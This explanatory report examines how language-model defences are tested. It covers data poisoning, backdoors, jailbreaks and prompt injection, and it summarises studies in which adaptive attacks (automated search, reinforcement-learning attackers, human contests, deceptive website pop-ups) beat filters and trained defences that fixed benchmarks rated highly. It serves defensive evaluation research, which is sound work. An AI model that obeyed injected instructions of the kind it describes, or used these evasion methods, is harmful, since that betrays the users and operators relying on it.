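# Why first-order adversarial evaluations understate risk: adaptive attacks and slow data poisoning

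## How attacks on AI models are tested

In an adversarial evaluation, testers try to make an AI system misbehave and count how often they succeed. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these evaluations before release, and researchers who propose a defence run them to show that it helps. In a first-order evaluation, testers use a fixed set of attacks or a generic attack method, chosen without regard to the defence being tested. Real attackers can study the defence before they act (an adaptive attack). They can also corrupt the data a model learns from instead of attacking the finished model (data poisoning), either all at once or gradually over months.

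### From web page to chatbot

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the model predicts text well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the training process with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. Later models go through much the same process.

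Training begins with raw text, mostly from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a non-profit's snapshot of billions of web pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it alongside derivatives such as C4, a filtered subset of English web text. Anyone who can publish a web page can place text where a crawler may collect it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses and leave users to download the contents. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve.

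*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists five sources of data besides crawling: existing public datasets, data from the developer's own products, licensed data, material that people write or annotate for the purpose, and the output of other models. Most of these involve outsiders as contributors, customers, suppliers or hired annotators. Product data has already caused trouble. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that updated itself from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

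Developers next use programs to filter the data, because they train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any staff could read. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the Swiss developers of an openly documented model of the same name did this. They applied consent and toxicity filters, then scored documents for quality. For part of their multilingual web text, they kept the best-scoring 33% in one stage of training and only the best 10% in another. In the last stage, from 13.5 to 15 trillion tokens, they refined the mixture again and sampled some of the highest-scoring data twice. An outsider normally has no access to the filter, but can write text that a quality filter would score well.

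What survives goes into pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The product, the base model, has absorbed a great deal of language and fact but does not dependably do what a user asks. Developers correct this in stages that use far less data:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good answers. People write some of these. Others come from another model: the developers of *ZetaGPT* (2026), a small reference implementation, used a public set of instruction-and-response pairs that GPT-4 had generated.
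- In preference training, people compare alternative answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
- In reinforcement learning, the language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards higher scores. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets out this loop step by step. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers; the ZetaGPT developers used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

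Poisoned items are harder to hide in a smaller dataset, but each item has more influence on the model, and the developer often doesn't know the people who supply them. Vassilev and colleagues note that instruction data and human feedback may come, by design, from a large number of participants. A dishonest participant can write a bad example or vote for the wrong answer.

A developer deploys a model either by hosting it and giving customers access through an interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to run and modify. Users can then type whatever they like, and other people can plant text in the web pages, emails and files that the model reads for a user. If the weights are public, anyone can also retrain the model and distribute the altered copy, and a company that builds on that copy inherits whatever its supplier put in it.

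### What an attacker wants and can reach

Calling a model "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and must never reveal the culprit. One threat model might describe a reader with an ordinary account and a free weekend who wants to know how a particular novel ends. Protecting the same secret from a rival who can hire a programming team and rent a room full of processors is a different problem.

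What an attacker knows depends largely on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate how a small change of wording would shift the output. A reader who has downloaded a model's weights at home has this access to that copy. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, like the reader using the same model at the library terminal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the black-box setting further, because some services return a probability for each possible token while others return only the finished text. The probabilities help an attacker a lot, since they show whether a failed attempt came close. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines gray-box access as partial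 knowledge of the model, such as its architecture without its weights.

Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box access is that it shows how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary. This applies even where such access seems unrealistic, as with a commercial model whose owner guards the weights. Knowledge of the model is also separate from knowledge of the defence, so an attacker who cannot see the weights may still have read the paper that describes the filter.

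Two attacks on finished language models recur in the literature. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past restrictions that the developer or operator has placed on the model's output. The library's reader carries out a harmless one by inventing a pretext to persuade the chatbot to name the murderer. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, doing its proper task. For example, a librarian might ask the chatbot to summarise reviews of a new novel, where one reviewer has hidden an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a cookbook. The injection has worked if the summary recommends the cookbook. The librarian did nothing wrong and may never learn why the recommendation appeared.

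Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one stretch of text. Nothing in the format guarantees that the model will summarise a document rather than obey instructions inside it. Definitions of the term vary. Vassilev and colleagues also count "direct" injections, in which the user overrides the operator's instructions, while Nasr and colleagues reserve the term for attacks by someone other than the user. The narrower definition is useful because it separates two kinds of attack that have different attackers and different victims.

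### Attacks on the training data

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by inserting, altering or removing training data. For example, a prankster might publish several hundred web pages saying that a fictional detective owned a ginger cat. If a crawler collects the pages and they pass the filters and the model learns from them, a library chatbot that uses the model may repeat the claim for as long as the model stays in use.

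The same web page can serve either kind of attack. When a deployed model reads a planted page to answer a question, the page can affect that answer and perhaps others in the same session, but it does not change the model's weights. When a developer trains a model on the page, it changes the weights and affects people who never see the page. However, the attacker has less control over this second kind of attack. Months may pass between planting the text and the model's release, and the attacker usually cannot tell whether the text got through the filters.

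Attackers also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they try to change. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters, published in 2008, in which researchers created training "spam" containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. The filter then flagged more and more genuine messages, until it was not worth using. Damage on this scale tends to be noticed because the usual measures of accuracy fall.

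Targeted poisoning changes the outcome for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. The NIST taxonomy includes a real case involving VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused that family to be misclassified. A general accuracy score can easily miss such a narrow change. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise odd or poisoned samples without performing noticeably worse on ordinary ones, which is a reason to expect this problem especially in large models.

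A backdoor is a learned behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. Otherwise the model acts normally. For example, a chatbot with a harmless backdoor might discuss novels in plain prose but switch to rhyming couplets whenever a question contains the words "blue teapot". In the first published attack of this type, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen category. Li and colleagues report that researchers have used specific tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers in text. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to come across it by chance.

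### An ordinary evaluation

Suppose the library's programmers have written a defence, perhaps a filter that checks each question before it reaches the chatbot, and want to know whether it works. They would normally start by choosing a benchmark, which is a published collection of attacks or of tasks to try attacks on. HarmBench is a common choice for jailbreaks. AgentDojo is often used for prompt injection. It tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars, and it places the attacks in the data that the tools return.

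The programmers run the attacks against the chatbot without the filter, then again with it. Each time they compute the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which the attack achieves its goal. If 60 of 200 attacks extract an ending from the unprotected chatbot and 4 of 200 do so from the protected one, they report that the rate fell from 30% to 2%. Published success rates against defended models are similarly low. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's static attacks against two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt. The developers of a third defence, MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

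An attack's success rate means little unless the study also states how many tries it allowed and whether it counted tries or targets. For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who may try ten times on each target will succeed on about 18% of targets, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. A study could report either figure for the same defence.

Evaluators must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Researchers usually have another model grade the thousands of outputs, but these graders make mistakes that an attack can exploit. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Evaluators also need to measure how useful the model is for ordinary requests, because a chatbot that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together, so that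 a gain in robustness does not hide a loss in another property.

Tests of defences against poisoning follow the same plan but cost much more. Researchers choose a known poisoning method, mix the poisoned examples it produces into clean data and train a model. They then measure how well the model performs on ordinary inputs and how often the planted behaviour appears. To test a defence, they repeat the process with the defence in place. Each change to the poison can require another training run, so researchers have a strong incentive to use only a few standard attacks.

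Researchers favour fixed sets for finished models too, in large part because they are cheaper to run. Replaying a stored attack may take a single query. GCG, a widely used automated method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, according to Nasr and colleagues. That is 256,000 queries to optimise one 20-token suffix. Skilled human attackers are expensive to hire, and their ability varies.

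Another laboratory can also repeat a fixed set of attacks next year, on the same defence or on a new version of the model, to see whether anything has changed. If two defences face identical attacks on the same model, a difference in their scores probably reflects a difference between the defences. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defences are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods, and they call for standardised benchmarks. Shared sets have only partly met the need for comparable results. When Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences, they found no unified procedure across them and had to follow each original paper's approach.

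The library's programmers have a test that is easy to run and repeat, that others can check, and in which 2% of the benchmark's attacks succeed. The next reader to try the chatbot may never have seen the benchmark, or may have studied it along with the description of the filter. The 2% may therefore not predict how often that reader's attacks would succeed.

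## First-order, adaptive and higher-order attacks

The term "first-order" has two senses in work on adversarial attacks, one of which comes from calculus. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied attackers who slightly alter an image's pixels so that a classifier mislabels it. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, a set of first derivatives showing how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, and change the pixels in whichever direction raises the error. Mądry and colleagues called an attacker who relies only on this information a first-order adversary, and described attackers who can only submit images and observe the results as "zero order".

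*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) mainly used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats the gradient step many times while keeping the image within a permitted distance of the original. The researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images, and the runs on any one image ended at very similar levels of error. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. Attacks that use second derivatives are not necessarily stronger. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), these attacks were weaker than gradient attacks in most experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

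In the other sense, used in the rest of this report, a test is first-order if the testers chose its attacks without regard to the defence, whether or not those attacks use first derivatives. Replaying a stored list of jailbreak prompts is therefore a first-order test, even though it involves no derivatives. If someone rewrites PGD to get round a particular defence, it still uses first derivatives but is an adaptive attack.

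Researchers also disagree about what makes an attack adaptive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for an attack fitted to the specific details of the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the attacker to use feedback. Its adaptive attacker watches how the deployed agent reacts and revises the injection, while its static attacker writes the injection in advance and never queries the target. The paper assumes that both attackers know how the defence works. Someone who reads about a filter and writes a single injection to suit it is therefore adaptive by the first definition and static by the second. The first definition is broader, and it is better for judging a defence because a defence can fail against either kind of attacker.

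"Higher-order" has no settled definition, and security writers use "second-order prompt injection" for at least two different things. *CommandSans* (2025) uses it for an attack that first targets the defence, by getting a model that removes hidden instructions to leave some of them in place. AppOmni, a security company, uses it for an attack in which one AI agent gets another to carry out unauthorised actions. The Hacker News (2025) repeated that usage in its report on ServiceNow's agents. Here, a higher-order attack is one that responds to the defence or alters the process that builds, updates or tests it. This includes adaptive attacks and the poisoning of data from which a defence learns.

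### Three scores for one defence

Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d, with the targets and the rule for counting a success held constant. An evaluator could then compute three different scores for d:

- The fixed score is the average of S(a, d) over a set F of attacks that the evaluator chose without regard to d.
- The best-response score is the maximum of S(a, d) over A, the set of all attacks that the attacker can afford within a budget B. The attacker chooses a after seeing d.
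- The poisoning score is the maximum of S(a, T(C + P)) over both a and P, within the same budget. C is the clean training data, P is the poison the attacker adds, and T is the whole procedure, filters included, that turns data into a defence. In place of a given d there is now T(C + P), which depends partly on the attacker.

Suppose the library from the earlier examples protects its chatbot with a filter that it retrains every month on readers' questions. The fixed score measures how well a published list of attacks works against this month's filter. For the best-response score, a reader studies the filter and looks for the question most likely to get past it. For the poisoning score, the reader can also spend several months submitting questions that train the filter to treat a certain phrasing as harmless, and then use that phrasing in an attack.

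An attacker who poisons data has to commit to *P* before the defence exists, and can choose *a* only after training has finished. Taking the maximum over *P* assumes that the attacker correctly predicts how the poison will affect training. A real attacker will often guess wrong and do worse than this maximum.

The best-response score can't fall when the attacker gains options. If a larger set A′ contains every attack in A, the attacker can still use the best attack from A, so the maximum over A′ is at least as high as the maximum over A. Similarly, the poisoning score is never below the best-response score for a defence trained on clean data, because the attacker can leave P empty. The best-response score is at least as high as the fixed score if the attacker can carry out every attack in F, because the fixed score is an average and an average never exceeds its largest input.

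Suppose the fixed score is an average and F contains two attacks, with success rates of 50% and 10%. The score is 30%. Adding a third attack that never works lowers it to 20%, although the defence is just as easy to break. An evaluator can therefore unintentionally make a defence look better by adding weak attacks to the test.

Averaging can also hide how well different attacks work together. Suppose the library protects the endings of ten novels. One attack extracts the first five endings and another extracts the other five. Each has a success rate of 50%, but a reader who uses the right attack for each novel gets all ten. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each target before averaging over targets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) applies this to image classifiers. It assembles a group of existing attacks that together come as close as possible to the best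 result for a given number of queries, records the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image, and ranks defences on that basis. This approximates the best-response score, but how closely depends on the pool of existing attacks.

Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large model, because there are too many possible inputs. Testers instead run a search and report the best attack it finds, which gives a lower bound. They can still check the search, because the true maximum cannot fall when an attacker gains capabilities. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to suspect a fault in the attack if an attacker who is allowed larger changes to an image appears to succeed less often, or if attackers who can see the weights do worse than those who can't.

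### When the fixed test picks the worse defence

Suppose the library is choosing between two filters. Defence X recognises the phrasings in a published benchmark and similar ones. Defence Y checks, rather crudely, whether the chatbot's answer gives away the culprit, however the question is phrased. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Success of known attacks | Success of the best response |
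|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 2% | 95% |
| Defence Y | 20% | 40% |

A first-order evaluation favours X by a factor of ten, but once readers adapt, X fails more than twice as often as Y. If the library buys the filter with the better test result, it gets the one that a determined reader can beat much more easily. If X and Y had ranked the same in both columns, the first-order evaluation would still have understated the success rates, but the library would have bought the right filter.

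The ranking of real defences can also reverse under adaptive attack. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training a model to ignore injected instructions. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to give the same output for both. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal state match across the two prompts just before it begins to answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models they tested, static attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. When they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, the attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

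The static and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks, so the size of the change for either defence means little. The reversal is still a reason to be wary of choosing a defence by its static results. Static tests can also fail to separate good defences from bad. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, another of the five models, both defences cut the success of static attacks to nearly zero, but neither held up against the trained attacker.

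### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on first-order evaluations rests on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection: attackers can learn about the defence; the test set omits the attacks they would devise in response; a defence's success on the test set does not predict its success outside it; and attackers have the resources for the extra effort. If all four hold, the attack success rate measured on a fixed test set will be lower than that of real attackers who adapt, possibly by a great deal.

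Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on ciphers, holds that designers should assume an attacker knows how the system works and let its security depend only on a small secret such as a key. This is the usual reply to operators who say attackers can't learn about a defence because its details are secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and say that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed set added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any convincing threat model to assume, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture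 and training algorithm and can send it queries.

Kerckhoffs's principle advises defenders to assume that attackers know how a defence works, but some attackers may not, and secrecy does have some effect. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time on a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions again. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing the wording of the substitute task. Their automated search still succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON, compared with 95% with full knowledge. An operator that relies on secrecy can't easily tell when attackers have learned the secret. Ignorance may be a larger obstacle for people who poison training data, because they rarely see a developer's filters.

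The premise that the tested set omits the attackers' responses is true almost by definition. But a large and varied set might contain an attack that works as well as those responses, and generic search methods such as GCG optimise their output against the defended model. Carlini and colleagues argue, however, that researchers developed existing attacks, and chose their default settings, against earlier defences, so they may well work badly on a new one. Their main example is gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model's gradients useless. This stops PGD without reducing the number of harmful inputs. An attacker who knows this can estimate the gradients from queries or use a different measure of error.

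Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct training data, such as a person's face, from a trained model. Earlier work suggested that models become harder to invert only by becoming easier to fool with altered images, but several newer defences seemed to escape this trade-off. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that these defences change the gradients the attacks depend on, but researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings. With adapted attacks and a better evaluator, the trade-off accounted much better for these defences, so part of their apparent privacy came from how researchers had tested them.

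Whether results on the tested set predict results outside it depends on the defence. He et al. explain that such results often don't generalise, because many defences against prompt injection judge whether text resembles known injections, and an attacker can reword an injection without changing what the agent is told to do. A defence that restricts what the agent may do, whatever it has read, should be less sensitive to wording. One such defence, Progent, runs outside the model and checks each action against a set of rules before the action takes effect.

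Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they hand-wrote to get past it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The static test was therefore a fair guide to the adaptive result. But an attacker who had both attacks could use the one that worked better, so 2.6% cannot be the best-response score. Narisetty and colleagues call the result a single small data point from a weak model and one attack template, and they did not test stronger, automatically optimised attacks. Rules about actions also don't prevent misleading answers. They could stop an injection from making the library's agent send an email, but not from making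 it recommend the wrong book.

Fixed tests are more informative when a defence fails them than when it passes. If a filter lets through 60% of the attacks in an old public collection, evaluators can reject it without trying an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

The most practical objection is that attackers may be unable to make the extra effort. Operators limit queries, charge for them and ban accounts that behave oddly, and some defences raise the number of queries an attack needs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that randomly rescales the scores a classifier returns, so an attacker can't easily tell whether the last change helped. An adaptive attacker can send several queries at each step and combine the answers. With 100 queries per step, the attacker's estimate followed the true error closely.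 But black-box attacks on image classifiers can already need over 100,000 queries, as Carlini and colleagues note, and if an attacker had to repeat each of them 100 times, an operator would have a good chance of noticing the more than ten million queries that resulted.

Query limits protect less than they appear to. An attacker can develop an attack on a similar model and use only the finished version on the target. Someone who plants injections in web pages may need to develop an attack only once and can then use it on many victims. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5, against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so even a limit of ten attempts would have let it succeed about a third of the time. If every attempt had had an independent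 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and further attempts on those gained little.

Security researchers often don't count the time or computation an attack needs as protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues say they study whether a defence breaks, not how hard it is to break, and they give no credit for resistance that a cluster of processors could overcome in 24 hours. That standard is reasonable for a secret worth millions, but a defence that takes a day to break on a rented cluster is very good protection for the ending of a detective novel. The budget B therefore has to come from the threat model, and an evaluation that omits it doesn't specify which attackers its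 score covers.

### Vulnerability and risk

All three scores measure vulnerability, which is how often an attempted attack succeeds. A simple estimate of risk multiplies that success rate by the number of attempts and the average harm per success. A 1% success rate can therefore be serious for a system that receives a million attempts. A very vulnerable system may carry little risk if nobody wants to attack it.

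This changes the choice between defences X and Y. Suppose a share q of all attempts come from attackers who use the best response, and the rest use known attacks. The overall success rate is (2 + 93q)% against X and (20 + 20q)% against Y. These rates are equal when q is about 0.25, so if a smaller share of attempts is adaptive and every success does the same harm, X is the better choice, as the fixed test indicated. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

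Attackers who adapt may have more to gain and do more damage per success than those who don't. If each of their successes is ten times as harmful, the break-even point drops to about 3% of attempts. The share of adaptive attacks can also rise quickly, because one skilled person can publish a successful attack for others to copy. A risk estimate based on last year's attackers can therefore become outdated even if the system hasn't changed.

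Whether a defence is worth its drawbacks depends on the risk. Carlini and colleagues observe that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, operators may find any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs unacceptable. They also doubt that many real attackers would profit from making a self-driving car misread road signs, although researchers often cite that threat. The library might reasonably accept an occasional spoiled ending if the alternative is a filter that rejects one legitimate question in ten.

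A fixed test can overstate risk as well as understate it. The testers may have assumed more access than real attackers get, or tested the chatbot without the query limits and human approvals that protect it in use. They may also count successes too generously. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. It also describes trivial attacks, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied, which give the user nothing new. The fixed score still cannot exceed the best-response score if both are measured with the same targets, the same definition of success and an attacker able to use every attack on the list.

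Adaptive tests can also overstate risk. He and colleagues took the highest success rate recorded against each defence on one model and averaged these rates, getting 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. They ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks require far more resources, so they ran those on only 40 cases, drawn from the ones they had found vulnerable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the choice of cases, and 41.8% is not an estimate of how often an adaptive attacker would succeed across all 420.

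## How far success rates rise when attackers adapt

For years, fixed tests misled researchers working on image classifiers. They published many defences against altered images, often with strong results, but other researchers frequently broke them soon afterwards. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, described earlier. Attacks designed to get round the masking beat six of the seven completely and the other in part.

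Designers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but their tests could still miss attacks that worked. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively, as reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers have little reason to keep attacking a defence once it appears to work, so a failed attack by outsiders is better evidence that it is robust.

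Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in other branches of the field, including defences against backdoors and data poisoning. They also argue that testing got worse when researchers turned to language models. With images, a short program that follows the gradient finds attacks far more reliably than a person could. Text is harder to search this way because it consists of separate tokens. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can only be swapped for a different one, which can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Automated attacks on language models are therefore slow, unreliable and computationally demanding, and skilled people often do better. Many researchers have settled for replaying old attacks or running a generic method such as GCG with little compute.

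### Twelve defences under attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight of the defences they tested. Later that year Nasr and colleagues published a larger test, of 12 defences in four families:

- Prompting defences change the instructions around untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
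- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to classify what goes into or comes out of the main one.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON, described earlier, is one. Another, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of injection.

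All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, and uses the most promising attempts to guide the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

In the gradient version, a program uses the model's weights to work out which tokens to swap. The researchers used it only against RPO, because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking language model is given the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. It submits a text, receives the result and tries again, for five rounds. It does this in 32 sessions per target, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to favour texts that scored well. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The program draws on the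 best ones for the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries. For the human version, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their attempts.

The table gives results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that use tools. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. The fixed attack is a standard injection template that comes with the benchmark.

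| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
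| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack in every case, but the search attack beat them in 71% and 89% of cases, respectively. The two prompting defences made almost no difference. Successful injections often presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's task, so a defence that only emphasises the user's request does little to stop them.

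The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so it could not show whether a defence worked. The search attack did show a difference between defences, as Spotlighting reduced its success rate from 75% to 47% while PromptGuard left it at 75%. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget could also reach high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

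The attacks in the table also took fairly few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude cases where it found none. PIGuard was the most resistant of the seven on this model, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The table omits MetaSecAlign because it is a separately trained model, not a defence added to Gemini or GPT-5 Mini. On the same benchmark, the search attack succeeded against it in 96% of cases, while its developers had reported 2% for fixed attacks. The researchers tested the other four defences on different benchmarks. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case tested.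 Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, but the attack evaded it and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The contestants also beat every defence they faced, although the organisers had not told them that one might be present and they adapted only to what they saw the agent do. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

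Nasr and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the 12 defences, because the tests differed between defences. They assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and attacked most of the defences individually. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios an injection could not succeed against such an agent, because nothing it read could change which actions it took. These defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it can know what to do next. Still, the 12 failures are much stronger evidence about defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text than about defences that limit what such text can affect.

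### How much of the rise comes from adapting

Success rates can rise in an adaptive test because the new attacks are better, even if the attacker has not studied the defence. Two studies from 2026 help to separate the effect of better attacks from the effect of adapting to the defence.

He et al. ran six adaptive attacks against seven defences on AgentDojo. The gap reported earlier, about 20 percentage points between static and adaptive success, came from one small model, Qwen3-4B. The gap was 11.5 points on another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same caveat about the choice of cases. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had some of the lowest static rates on Qwen3-4B, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Nasr et al. found much higher rates for the same three defences. The attacks used by He et al. may have been weaker, or the small models may have been less able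 to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

He and colleagues also tried to defend the model by training it on adaptive attacks. They used reinforcement learning to generate the attacks, but the attacking model kept returning to two templates that worked, so the defended model learned little about other attacks. A search attack still succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% against the undefended model. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of static attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

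They then rewarded the attacking model for variety and trained the defended one to reason about whether each action followed from the user's request. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting defence, RETA, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. This result is much better than any in the table above. However, RETA's designers ran the tests themselves, and many image defences looked equally good when only their designers had tested them.

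*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of test on the same defences for agents that operate websites for a user. Some of these agents see only a screenshot, while others also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. For each kind of agent, the researchers built 180 pages with pop-ups that looked like routine notices but had buttons leading to an attacker's page or file. The screenshot did not show where the buttons led. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the attacker's sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence intervened.

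For the adaptive test, a language model received a description of the defence but not its weights or code. It could revise each pop-up and test it against the defended agent up to ten times per page. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times, so one lucky success during the search did not count. The table shows success rates, in percent, against agents that also see the list of page elements. The older pages come from an existing benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly.

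| Defence | Older fixed pages | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 89.3 | not tested |
| WARD-2B | 0.0 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
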